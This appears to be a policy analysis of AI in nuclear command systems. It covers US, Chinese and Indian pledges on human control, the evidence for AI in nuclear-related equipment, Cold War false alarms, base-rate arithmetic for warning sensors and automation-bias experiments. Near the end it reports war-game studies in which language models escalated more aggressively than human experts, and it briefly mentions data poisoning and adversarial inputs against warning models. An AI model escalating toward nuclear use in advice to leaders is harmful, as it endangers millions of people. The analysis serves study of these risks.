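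The American promise is harder to keep when the AI model belongs to another part of the armed forces. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, warns that AI in conventional intelligence work could influence nuclear decisions without the decision-makers knowing. He wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment used to develop nuclear options. Without it, officials could not put a person in the loop because they would not know that AI was involved.

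**Ranking options.** Software might rank a dozen prepared strike plans by expected damage and risk of escalation. If American planners reviewed the ranking before the president saw it, they would satisfy either version of the promise. If it went directly to the president, a government lawyer could argue that the president was the human in the loop. The 2022 wording makes that argument harder, since ranking the plans looks like a critical action that would need its own human in the loop. The Chinese and Indian sentences do not restrict the ranking, even if the software presents only one plan. None of the texts addresses whether a leader who accepts the top recommendation has really decided, which depends on how people treat advice from machines.

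**Sending the order.** Once a president has authorised a strike, software could compose the encrypted message, find the links that still work and send it. Section 1638 upholds the principle of "positive human actions in execution", which crews would satisfy by authenticating the order and launching the missiles. Those actions might also satisfy the May 2026 report. Under the 2022 wording, someone would probably also have to approve the choice of route, because a message sent through a compromised link might never arrive, so the missing phrase matters most at this stage.

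A system that fired the missile automatically on receiving the message, with no crew, would conflict with both the 2026 report and the principle in section 1638. It would be compatible with India's promise, because people would already have made the decision. It might also be compatible with China's, because the white paper calls for human control "to prevent unauthorized actions", and a launch on a genuine order would be authorized.

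In a crisis, leaders might switch on a system to retaliate if they are killed, which would launch if sensors registered nuclear explosions and contact with the capital was lost. The American report forbids such a system even if the president is considered to have made the decision in advance, because it also requires a human in the loop when the decision is executed. If the system sent its order to crews instead of firing the missiles itself, the crews would supply the human action that section 1638 calls for. But the system would still have determined without a person that the conditions for retaliation existed, which goes against the commitment to keep a human in the loop when informing decisions.

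Whether China's promise rules out an autonomous launch depends on what "control" means. Leaders who set the conditions for a launch could claim to control the decision even if they were dead when the launch happened. The Chinese text of the white paper makes that claim difficult to defend, because it requires weapons to be "always" under human control. Bessent's account would also rule out an autonomous launch, but only if the system counted as "SI", and a simple trigger would not. India's promise that humans will take the decision is slightly stricter, though its officials could also argue that humans had taken the decision in advance.

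**Launching an AI-guided missile.** If a person orders the launch of a nuclear-armed missile, the decision to launch satisfies all three promises. The promises are harder to apply if the missile can pick a different target on the way. The American promise would exclude this for a nuclear warhead, because the Pentagon's 2012 definition requires a person to select specific targets. For a conventional warhead, the looser standard of "appropriate" human judgement would apply. China's "always under human control" cannot require supervision until impact, because China's own ballistic missiles don't meet that standard. It is unclear what it does require after launch. India's promise covers only the decision to use the weapon.

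A similar case arose during the conflict of May 2025, when, according to Su and colleagues, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance and target recognition at Pakistan. One strike was aimed at the Nur Khan air base, near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that Pakistan had only 30 to 45 seconds to assess whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead. India's promise, made five months later, would not have applied, because India used no nuclear weapon. The danger was that Pakistan might have believed the missile was nuclear, and a promise that binds the country launching a missile does not cover that.

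### The case for vague words, and the reply

Rivals can agree more easily on a vague statement than on an exact one. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the 2024 affirmation on roughly these grounds, calling human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons a "straightforward proposition" and "a good place to start", according to The Edge Singapore. Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024) quotes an equally general White House statement about the risks of military AI.

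The timing gives this argument some support. Two months before the meeting with Biden, China declined to endorse the broader text from the summit in South Korea, as AFP reported in *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024). If Biden's officials had insisted on covering every critical action, they might have reached no agreement. Chatham House judges in *Xi and Trump won’t discuss China’s growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) that the narrower statement helped because it reduced concern that major nuclear powers might automate launch decisions.

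Vagueness also protects secrets. A definition precise enough to test might reveal which sensors feed which headquarters, how long an officer has to confirm an alert, and what happens if the officer does not answer. An enemy could use these details to plan an attack. A government that fears a strike on its leaders may prefer to leave an enemy unsure whether retaliation would be automatic.

One objection is that a promise compatible with almost any system reassures nobody. China and India could use AI to warn of attacks, rank options and send orders without breaking their promises. Su and colleagues cite experts who say that commitments to human control offer "little more than an illusion of safety" unless benchmarks and rules accompany them. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the Biden–Xi declaration was not a formal agreement. In November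 2026 the Congressional Research Service still found it unclear whether either country had taken any steps in line with it. It is hard to see what such a step would be, because as far as anyone knows, humans already controlled the decision to use nuclear weapons in both countries, so both could comply without changing anything.

The need for secrecy does not justify this much vagueness. The American report lists the stages it covers without revealing any equipment. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes keeping warning algorithms physically disconnected from launch authority and not letting AI select targets for nuclear war plans. A government could announce either rule without disclosing the location of a radar or the length of a checking procedure, though its rivals would have to trust that it was following the rule.

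The narrow promises still offer some reassurance. India's promise, and probably China's, would rule out a machine that decided on its own to launch nuclear weapons, and that was worth settling first. The most useful clarification now would be that a decision made in advance does not count as human control. This would remove the main doubt about whether the Chinese and Indian promises allow automatic retaliation, without revealing how either country detects an attack.

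## What is known about AI in the three states' nuclear-related systems

Outsiders cannot check these promises against the command systems because all three governments keep those systems secret. They can study the missiles, aircraft, satellites and weapons laboratories connected to them, along with purchasing records. The fullest search of this material for signs of AI is Saalman's February 2026 survey for SIPRI. She names dozens of systems, but for most of them the only evidence is that there is a good reason to use AI there.

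### What Saalman did

Saalman worked almost entirely from open sources. For policy, she used official documents such as white papers, posture reviews and statements to the UN. Chinese and Indian officials have published little about AI in nuclear equipment, so for equipment she used technical journals, news reports, trade magazines and company websites. She picked the systems "with the strongest potential for AI integration" and sorted them by the job AI might do, such as guiding a missile, analysing images or predicting repairs. Her category of "nuclear-related" systems is broad, including power reactors and nuclear fusion research as well as missiles, bombers and drones that might spy on them.

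She concludes that reports on equipment are a better starting point for talks than official statements, because they are easier to compare across the three states. Chinese and American officials can hardly compare their rules on informing a leader, because only the United States has published one. They could compare how each country checks software that picks out ships in satellite images, and neither would have to reveal anything about its command posts.

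Even comparable reports can be unreliable. Many of the American entries rest on government web pages, many of the Chinese ones on a single study of military contracts, and many of the Indian ones on defence news sites. Companies also benefit from describing a product as AI. Saalman herself acknowledges that information about the exact role of AI in a system is not always available.

Her executive summary also presents as fact some uses of AI that the body of her survey treats as conjecture. In the summary, she writes that China "has integrated" better guidance in the DF-26 missile and better decision-making in the H-20 bomber. In the body, she writes that AI pattern recognition "would" help the DF-26 to hit moving ships and that the bomber "may have some level of AI inclusion".

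This matters because other researchers build on the survey. Kristensen and Korda cite it when they assume that AI works mainly in support roles and not in launch authority. In *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) warn of an "echo chamber" in which reports repeat each other's estimates without readers noticing. The article is part of the Nuclear Notebook, a long-running series of counts of each state's nuclear forces.

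### Sorting the evidence

The table sorts the survey's main items by strength of evidence. "Confirmed" means a government or one of its officials has stated that AI is in use. "Documented" means there is a contract, test, announcement or research, but this does not prove that anything entered service. "Inferred" means the claim rests on reasoning that AI would help or that a similar machine elsewhere has it. The last column gives each item's nuclear role, which differs from the survey's description for several weapons.

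| State | Item | Basis | Grade | Nuclear role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Warhead simulation and inspection | Energy Department statements | Confirmed | Yes, in upkeep |
| United States | OpenAI models at national laboratories | Announced agreement | Documented | Partly; also general science |
| United States | B-52H inspection drones and sensor pods | Air Force trials and plans | Documented | Yes |
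| United States | F-35 repair forecasting | Supplier's account of a contract | Documented | F-35A only |
| United States | AI-piloted X-62 | Test flights | Documented | None; a test aircraft |
| United States | B-2A bomber | Similarity to the B-52H | Inferred | Yes |
| United States | NC3 radios and terminals | An Air Force list of work areas | Inferred | Yes |
| China | Software for images, text and data | Contracts from 2020 | Documented | None shown |
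| China | Image analysis on the Jilin-1 satellite | Press report | Documented | None shown |
| China | Prediction of hypersonic flight paths | Press report of research | Documented | Could serve missile warning |
| China | Research at the warhead laboratory | Published papers | Documented | Possible |
| China | DF-26 guidance | Usefulness | Inferred | Yes, for some missiles |
| China | H-6N bomber | Usefulness | Inferred | Yes |
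| China | H-20 bomber | Usefulness | Inferred | Expected; not in service |
| China | DF-17 and CJ-10 missiles | Usefulness | Inferred | Unproven for the DF-17; none for the CJ-10 |
| India | Missile production | Laboratory director's statement | Confirmed | Agni and Prithvi, not Akash |
| India | Rafale image processor | A French product | Inferred | Possible |
| India | Mirage 2000H and Jaguar IS | French upgrades to French Mirages | Inferred | Yes |
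| India | Warship monitoring | Think-tank paper | Inferred | Unclear |

Only two of these items are confirmed, and both concern making or maintaining weapons rather than deciding to use them.

### The American laboratories and forces

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which builds and maintains American warheads for the Energy Department, released an AI strategy in March 2024. The United States has not conducted an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so its engineers assess ageing warheads by inspecting parts and running simulations. An AI model trained on the results of slow physics simulations can quickly estimate the result for a new case, which lets designers try many more options. Engineers can also use AI to compare inspection data with a simulation's predictions. Saalman reports that the strategy also covers the search for new materials and the certification of manufactured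 parts.

According to the Energy Department, AI already helps with simulation, monitoring the stockpile and detecting illicit nuclear activity abroad. Mistakes could be serious, since a flawed model might pass a defective part. But engineers usually have months to find such a mistake and can test the part itself, which makes this work very different from judging a missile warning.

Commercial models reached the US national laboratories on a large scale in 2025. That January, OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists there would use its latest models, and that it would work with Microsoft to install one on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The 15,000 was a planned maximum, not a count of users. OpenAI described its nuclear weapons work as reducing the risk of war and securing materials and weapons, with help from its own researchers who held security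 clearances. The announcement is good evidence that a commercial model was going into a weapons laboratory, but not that the model designs warheads, let alone advises anyone on using them.

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up research with AI in fields including fusion, semiconductors and biotechnology. Within about a week, the nuclear security agency was publicising its part in it. In less than a year, AI at the laboratories had grown from one company's announcement into a presidential programme, although much of that programme is unrelated to weapons. Saalman's evidence stops at about that point. The main development affecting the laboratories' suppliers in 2026 is Trump's February order that federal agencies stop using Anthropic's technology. The order applied to the Energy Department, so a laboratory that builds its work around one company's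 model risks losing access to that model at short notice.

There is less evidence about deployed weapons. Saalman found no explicit mention of AI being used in the Trident submarine missile, and notes that the guidance system of the land-based Minuteman III does not learn or adapt. For the B-52H bomber, the Air Force has tried drones that photograph the aircraft's surface for maintenance crews, and in 2023 it announced plans for pods carrying AI-driven sensors. Saalman thinks the B-2A probably has similar tools because it has similar needs, which is plausible, but she cites no document that shows it.

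Some of the fighter aircraft have little to do with nuclear weapons. The X-62 is a modified F-16 that the military uses for experiments, and an AI pilot flew the secretary of the Air Force in it in May 2024. Saalman describes the X-62 and the F-22 as technically nuclear-capable. Some F-16s do have a nuclear role, but the F-22 has no known nuclear mission. The F-35 has a clearer nuclear link, since Kristensen and Korda list the F-35A among the aircraft in the American nuclear modernisation programme. The software company C3 AI says that the F-35 programme office chose its platform to predict which aircraft will need repairs. Such predictions could affect how many jets are ready to fly without changing who orders them to take off.

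AI would matter most in the modernisation of NC3, but the survey has almost no firm information on its use there. Saalman identifies places where AI could be used from a list of work areas at the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center, including radio receivers, aircrew terminals and the president's conferencing system. The Congressional Research Service describes many of the modernisation programmes, including new infrared warning satellites, a replacement for the flying command post and a new aircraft to relay orders to submarines. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $3.5 billion for missile warning and tracking from space, and counted on another $9.4 billion from a separate law. The Service mentions AI only when discussing the policy on keeping humans in the loop. Its primer is short and unclassified, so AI could be part of any of these programmes without appearing in it.

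### Chinese contracts, satellites and flight paths

Much of what Saalman reports about Chinese purchases comes from a 2021 study by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. They examined contracts that the PLA and state arms companies awarded in 2020. The Strategic Support Force, which handled space and cyber operations before it was disbanded, ordered software to analyse geographical images and a system to process text in several languages. The ground forces hired 4Paradigm, which sells tools that build decision-making models automatically.

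These are real transactions, so they are much stronger evidence than speculation about what a missile might contain. But a contract does not show that the supplier delivered, that the product worked or that anyone still uses it six years later. Saalman does not name the nuclear-armed Rocket Force as a buyer, though this may reflect secrecy, because the PLA would be least likely to advertise contracts for nuclear command. Product names can also mislead. EverSec won an order for an "early warning platform" that was meant to detect cyberattacks, not missiles.

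The evidence on satellites is more recent but weaker than it looks. In April 2022 the news site Asia Times reported that AI on the commercial Jilin-1 satellite identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. In the technical sense, precision is the share of flagged objects that a system has identified correctly, so a system could score 95 per cent and still miss most of the ships in an image.

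Saalman also reports that a Chinese satellite with AI tracked an American aircraft carrier in May 2022, and that details emerged in May 2024 of another satellite, Taijing-4 03, that had photographed a naval base in Virginia. Her only reference for either claim is the same Asia Times article, which predates both events and so cannot support the claims, though they may well be true. Finding a carrier in port or at sea is a conventional military task, but the software would bear on nuclear forces if it could also find missile launchers or submarines.

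The research on hypersonic weapons is closer to nuclear command. After its engines burn out, a ballistic missile follows a largely predictable path, so a computer can calculate where it will land. A hypersonic glide vehicle steers through the atmosphere after a rocket releases it, so a defender has to estimate its next moves from its earlier ones. In June 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that researchers at the PLA Air Force's Early Warning Academy had developed AI to predict these moves. Saalman mentions the work while discussing AI in China's own gliders, but software that predicts a glider's course is more obviously useful for defending against another country's. If the PLA used it, the software's estimate of the target could affect whether Chinese leaders believed that an attack was aimed at their nuclear forces. The newspaper's report describes research and does not show that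 any Chinese warning centre has such a program.

The China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear warheads and is a rough counterpart to the American laboratories, has published work on using neural networks to simulate the debris from very fast collisions and to image clouds of particles. The papers don't show whether its warhead designers use these methods.

For missiles and bombers, Saalman relies almost entirely on inference, and some of the weapons cited are poor examples of nuclear systems. Kristensen and colleagues find that nobody has substantiated earlier claims of a nuclear role for the DF-17, a missile that carries a glider. The Pentagon suggested such a role in 2022 and then dropped the suggestion. Kristensen and colleagues also judge that China has no nuclear cruise missiles in its active stockpile, which rules out the CJ-10. The H-6N bomber does have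 a nuclear mission, with perhaps 20 aircraft assigned to it. The H-20 is supposed to replace it eventually, but in February 2026 the general in charge of US bombers said that China was "just not there yet". Crews are therefore not yet using any decision aids that the H-20 may carry.

### Indian factories, aircraft and ships

India's best-supported case is in missile production. In February 2025 the director of the Defence Research and Development Laboratory, a state missile laboratory, said that it was using AI to streamline production of the Agni, Prithvi and Akash missiles. Saalman cites a defence news site for this rather than an official text, but the claim is specific and comes from the laboratory's head. She adds that AI could analyse materials, aerodynamics and engine performance to find flaws before assembly, but this describes what such software can do, not what the laboratory has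 said in detail.

She also describes all three missiles as carriers of nuclear warheads. Agni and Prithvi are, but Akash is an air-defence missile, and NTI's *Arsenal and Missile Types* does not include it among India's nuclear delivery systems. India is still expanding the Agni family. According to Telangana Today's *India's nuclear arsenal estimated at 190 warheads* (2026), the latest Nuclear Notebook on India attributes about 30 of the country's 190 warheads to new missiles still in production. AI might help India build those missiles faster or with fewer defects, but it would not change who can order their use.

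The evidence that India's nuclear aircraft use AI is weaker. Saalman writes that the Rafale fighters France delivered between 2016 and 2022 include a processor from the French company Thales that handles images up to 100 times faster than earlier models. One of the articles she cites, from November 2024, describes an AI-driven upgrade to a pod that the aircraft carries. The upgrade was announced after the jets were delivered, so they would have it only if India bought it later, and Saalman gives no evidence that it did.

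The Rafale's nuclear role is also less certain than that of India's older jets. Kristensen (2024) counts the Mirage 2000H and the Jaguar IS as nuclear aircraft but puts the Rafale in brackets. The evidence of AI is weaker for the older jets than for the Rafale. Saalman calls the extent of AI in them unclear, though she suggests that India's Mirages may have some because France has upgraded its own.

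She reports, citing a 2023 paper from the Observer Research Foundation, that the Indian Navy "is thought to be" adding AI to the system that monitors engines, electrical power and damage on its next warships, including nuclear vessels. Such a system could warn a submarine's crew of a failing pump and so help keep the boat on patrol, but it would have no part in targeting or firing missiles. Other Indian entries, including face recognition, fusion research and semiconductor factories, have even less connection to nuclear weapons. The factories count because advanced chips can help model nuclear explosions, but that reasoning would make almost any advanced computer industry nuclear-related.

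### Dual-capable weapons and shared sensors

AI in conventional systems is relevant here because the three states do not keep conventional and nuclear technology separate. Building one missile or aircraft for both kinds of warhead can cost less than building two, and a satellite that provides surveillance or relays signals for conventional forces can do the same for nuclear ones. Using AI to improve conventional forces may therefore also improve nuclear forces, whether or not anyone intended it.

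China's DF-26 missile is the clearest example. Some analysts have described a "fast switch" that would let crews replace a conventional warhead with a nuclear one even after loading the missile on its vehicle. Kristensen and colleagues doubt the switch is that easy, because the nuclear mission needs special hardware, software and staff. They also think most DF-26s have conventional missions. AI for hitting moving ships would presumably go into an anti-ship version first. But one brigade, at Korla in China's far west, reportedly has both missions, so an AI tool bought for its conventional strikes would reach officers who may also have to prepare nuclear ones.

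In India, the mixing of conventional and nuclear roles extends to fighter aircraft. If India fitted its Rafales with faster image processors, it would probably do so for reconnaissance and conventional bombing. If the government later gave those aircraft a nuclear mission, they would already carry the processors, so no new purchase would reveal the change.

US sensors and communications serve both nuclear and conventional forces, although Kristensen and Korda do not list the United States among the five countries with dual-capable missiles in service. The Congressional Research Service notes that the military's hardened communications satellites connect both forces, and that some missile-warning radars are also part of missile defence. If the Space Force bought AI to steer conventional messages around jamming on those satellites, the software could end up handling nuclear orders too, because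 they would travel over the same satellites. Hays expects this overlap to continue, since the new NC3 has to fit in with a wider Pentagon effort to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services.

A government could therefore truthfully report buying no AI for nuclear command even as AI spread through equipment that nuclear command uses. A more informative question is whether a program's output can reach the people who assess an attack or pass on an order, regardless of which budget paid for it.

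### Warning and launch authority

Very little is public about AI in missile warning. The most direct American evidence is Northrop Grumman's software for rejecting false missile tracks, still in development in 2024, and NORAD's Pathfinder tool, which merges sensor data. Saalman's survey includes neither. For China, besides the research on glider paths, she lists a project that a state missile company began in 2015 to recognise targets by combining data from several radars. She names no Indian program for missile warning. This evidence makes it likely that American and Chinese engineers want AI for warning, but it does not show how much weight an officer on watch gives to the AI's output or whether the officer could overrule it in time.

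The survey contains no evidence, of any grade, of an AI system that can authorise a nuclear launch. This is mildly reassuring, and more so for the United States, where budgets and congressional hearings would make such a project more likely to become public. But it is not strong evidence that no such system exists. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation, in the 1980s, and the public learned of it only after the Cold War.

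Each government's own account of its procedures gives launch authority to people, which is the better reason to think they still hold it. In April 2026, for instance, China told the NPT Review Conference that its forces raise their alert level on the order of the Central Military Commission. Analysts cited by Kristensen and colleagues describe six stages of alert, ending with a formal launch order from the commission. Neither account reveals what information would lead the commission to act, or whether software would filter that information first.

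Members of the US Congress can find out more than outsiders can. By law, the Pentagon must assess every year how well NC3 would withstand cyberattacks, and Congress has also ordered an independent review of the risk of unauthorised or mistaken nuclear use. Investigators with this access could ask who approves a warning before it moves up the chain of command. Outsiders cannot tell from contracts, satellite photographs or product brochures, because a program that waits for an officer's approval and one that sends its alert straight on may be the same software with one setting changed.

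## Whether a human decision still counts when AI supplies the warning and the options

Requiring an officer to approve every alert before it goes up the chain accomplishes little if the officer cannot tell a good alert from a bad one. Supporters and opponents of AI in nuclear command disagree mainly about whether officers can tell the difference.

Supporters expect AI to reduce false alarms and give leaders more time. Michael Depp and Paul Scharre argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI could lower nuclear risk by improving early warning, provided its designers allow for the weaknesses of both people and machines. Critics expect that leaders with only minutes to act will approve whatever the machine presents. Shanahan warns that AI may give leaders false confidence in what they are told, and that in a real crisis nobody may have time to ask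 how software shaped the intelligence. He considers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, a particular danger under stress and short deadlines.

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to remove humans from nuclear decisions. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, urges the Pentagon to use language models to study how crises escalate, but thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, sees benefits from AI in maintenance and planning but includes meaningful human control among his five principles. The useful question is therefore which errors the remaining human can catch, and there is some historical evidence on this.

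### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon's command centre telephoned William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. Odom (1979) reported later that day, in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, that one of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile, which would land off Oregon. It was a false alarm. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call*, Odom called the experience "chilling" and said it had made him wonder how to use the four or five minutes he thought were left.

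Five weeks later, on 9 November, screens at NORAD showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, wrote an explanation for Carter, which Odom forwarded in *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). It said that a simulated attack used for testing had got into the live warning display, and that the system had automatically sent the same picture to other command centres. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that test software had crossed into the display for reasons nobody could explain, and that NORAD's commander later acknowledged that engineers could not reproduce the failure. This corrects the many accounts that blame a technician for loading the wrong training tape, including the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

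Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed that the reported attack did not match the sensor data. The warning satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches and the radars no missiles. The officers could tell because sensor data reached them by direct lines as well as through NORAD's computers. They concluded in under six minutes that the attack was false and never called the conference that would have included the president. NORAD still launched ten fighters, and the president's flying command post took off, though he was not on board.

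Robert Gates, later a defence secretary, told a more frightening version in his memoirs. Brzezinski heard by phone of 250 missiles and then of 2,200, decided that the United States had to hit back, and was a minute from calling Carter when a third call cancelled the alarm. Three such calls are hard to fit into Brown's six minutes, and Gates was retelling someone else's story. But in both versions the alarm ended because other sensors showed nothing.

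The same check worked in June 1980, when a NORAD computer began putting 2s in place of zeros in its routine messages, an error the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent chip. The messages showed 2 and then 200 incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines before commanders saw that the sensors had detected no missiles.

The best-known Soviet case came on 26 September 1983. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes high tension over new American missiles due in Europe, with Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov in command of an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. The computer reported one American missile launch and then four more, but Petrov judged the warning false. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he expected an American first strike to be a barrage rather than five missiles, he distrusted the satellites, and ground radar, which would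 have picked up real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual. An article in the AI Incident Database traces the alarm to a satellite that mistook sunlight reflected off clouds for launches. Programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections.

Supporters of AI can fairly cite the 1983 false alarm, because a better classifier might have recognised the reflection and Petrov would not have received an alarm. The November 1979 false alarm is better evidence for the critics. The sensors worked, but the computer that combined their reports into one display was at fault, and an AI tool that merges sensor feeds would do the same job. People caught the fault because they could check the underlying data directly.

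Brown told Carter that the episode was reassuring, since the system put "human judgment in a position to override computer mistakes". Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist whose criticism the National Security Archive summarises, was less reassured, because officers might have been more nervous if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night or if relations had been worse. The historical record is also a biased sample. It contains only successes, because a failure to catch a false alarm might have led to nuclear war. It therefore shows that people can catch false alarms, but not how reliably they do.

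### Why nearly every alarm is false

An example shows why warning is difficult even with excellent equipment. Suppose a system examines 10,000 ambiguous events a year, such as rocket tests, fires and reflections, and wrongly labels 0.1% of them as attacks. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the system would detect 99% of real attacks.

The system then raises about 10 false alarms a year and, on average, 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099 true ones, or roughly one every thousand years. Only about one alarm in 10,000 is real, even though the system judges harmless events correctly 99.9% of the time, because harmless events are so much more common than attacks. An officer who knew only the 99.9% figure would greatly overestimate the chance that an alarm was real.

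Now suppose that the state acts only when a second sensor of equal quality, working on a different physical principle, reports the same attack. If the two sensors err independently, both will misread the same harmless event one time in a million. That makes 0.01 false alarms a year, or one a century. Both would detect a real attack 98% of the time, which gives 0.00098 true alarms a year. The chance that an alarm is real is 0.00098 ÷ (0.00098 + 0.01), or about 9%. That is about 900 times the chance with one sensor, though the state is slightly more likely to miss a real attack.

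The best argument for using AI in warning is that it could improve on this a great deal. If a separate model for each sensor cut that sensor's false-alarm rate to 0.01%, and the errors stayed independent, a joint false alarm would occur once in 10,000 years and about 91% of alarms would be real.

A single model that interpreted both feeds would put that independence at risk, because its flaws could affect both readings. If those flaws caused only 1% of the first sensor's false alarms to repeat on the second, the chance that an alarm on both sensors is real would drop from 9% to under 1%. If all of them repeated, the screen would still show two confirmations, but the chance would fall back to 1 in 10,000.

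| Arrangement | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10 a year | About 0.01% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 1 in 100 years | About 9% |
| Two independent sensors, each improved tenfold by its own AI model | 1 in 10,000 years | About 91% |
| Two sensors that share 1% of their errors | 1 in 9 years | About 0.9% |
| Two sensors that share 10% of their errors | 1 a year | About 0.1% |

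The safer design, then, is to give each sensor its own model and leave the comparison to a simple rule or a person. But this design could miss an attack that fusion would detect by combining signs too faint to mean much separately, which is the appeal of tools like NORAD's Pathfinder. Separate models may also share flaws if the same contractor trained them on the same simulated attacks.

If a crisis raised the chance of attack that year to 1 in 10, about 10 in 11 alarms from two independent sensors would be real. Leaders would be right to take an alarm far more seriously, but about 1 in 11 would still be false. A crisis also produces more ambiguous events, because both sides start moving their forces.

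### Missing data and false data

Engineers can estimate a warning system's false-alarm rate fairly easily by running it on a year of ordinary events and counting the mistakes. Its detection rate is harder to measure. To be 95% confident that a system catches at least 99% of attacks, they would need to see it catch about 300 in a row, and no state has records of even one. Simulations contain only what their designers thought to include. Test launches give real heat and radar signatures, but only for a few missiles at a time and without anyone jamming or destroying the sensors.

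The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which reports on a meeting of 30 nuclear and AI specialists, lists distribution shift among AI's main weaknesses. Distribution shift is a trained model's unreliability in unfamiliar conditions, and a real nuclear attack would be an extreme case of it.

Independence is also hard to test. In the example above, two good sensors should agree on a false alarm once a century, so engineers have to infer their independence from the physics and the design. Even if the sensors shared 1% of their errors, there would be about a one-in-three chance of no shared false alarm in ten years of operation.

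An enemy can also supply false data. Changes to an input that are too slight for a person to notice can make a model misclassify it, and an attacker with access to the training data can insert errors there, which is called data poisoning. To make two independent sensors report a false attack, someone would have to imitate both a rocket's heat and a radar echo. If one model interprets the data from both, the attacker can concentrate on deceiving that model.

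Shanahan describes a different kind of manipulation, aimed at leaders. An adversary could fake a recording of a rival politician or general, or use a language model to write disinformation that distorts the signs analysts watch for. This could make leaders think an attack much more likely than it was and believe the next alarm, without anyone tampering with the sensor that raised it.

### How people treat a machine's advice

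The main experiments on automation bias in security settings used a much simpler task than nuclear warning. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China but not India. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received an opinion attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The opinion was right or wrong at random.

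Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. However, their measure counts all switches, including those to the right answer, which are not errors.

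A follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), came closer to measuring errors. It gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are shares of all trials in these rounds, including those in which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

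Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues take as a sign that people distrust algorithms more often than they over-trust them. This figure is less solid because it seems to include people who kept an answer that the AI agreed with. The number of trials behind it is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

The critics' prediction looks too strong given these results. Even with only seconds to answer, most people did not repeat a machine's obvious mistake, and people with military training did better. The cadets' advantage may not come from training alone, though. They were also more accurate in practice rounds (77% correct against 52%), and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

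The more serious limit is that participants could see the aircraft, whereas a president cannot see a missile and must rely on what officers and software report. The finding about easier rounds is weak evidence of how people act when they have nothing to check the advice against. The experiment also could not test for errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert.

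The cadets also switched answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing", compared with 4.6% when it was described as still in testing. Trusting a tested system more is sensible if the label is accurate, but nuclear certification would be a very persuasive label, and nobody can test a warning model against a real attack. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. If AI reduced false alarms from ten a year to one a century, the officer on duty when that one occurred would probably never have seen the system fail.

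Distrust of automated systems can also be deadly. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it, according to Kahn and colleagues. But relying on automation can be deadly too. In 2003, errors in the Patriot air-defence system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn say the organisation involved was used to relying on the automated settings. Officers therefore need some way of knowing when scepticism is justified, not just instructions to be more sceptical. The obvious way is to check a separate source of data.

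### Language models in simulated crises

Advice on how to respond to a launch is harder to check than a warning of one, because there is no known right answer to compare it with. Researchers have therefore put language models into war games to see what they choose. Among the early studies, Rivera and colleagues found in 2024 that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, and found the models more aggressive and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. The models in both studies are now long out of date.

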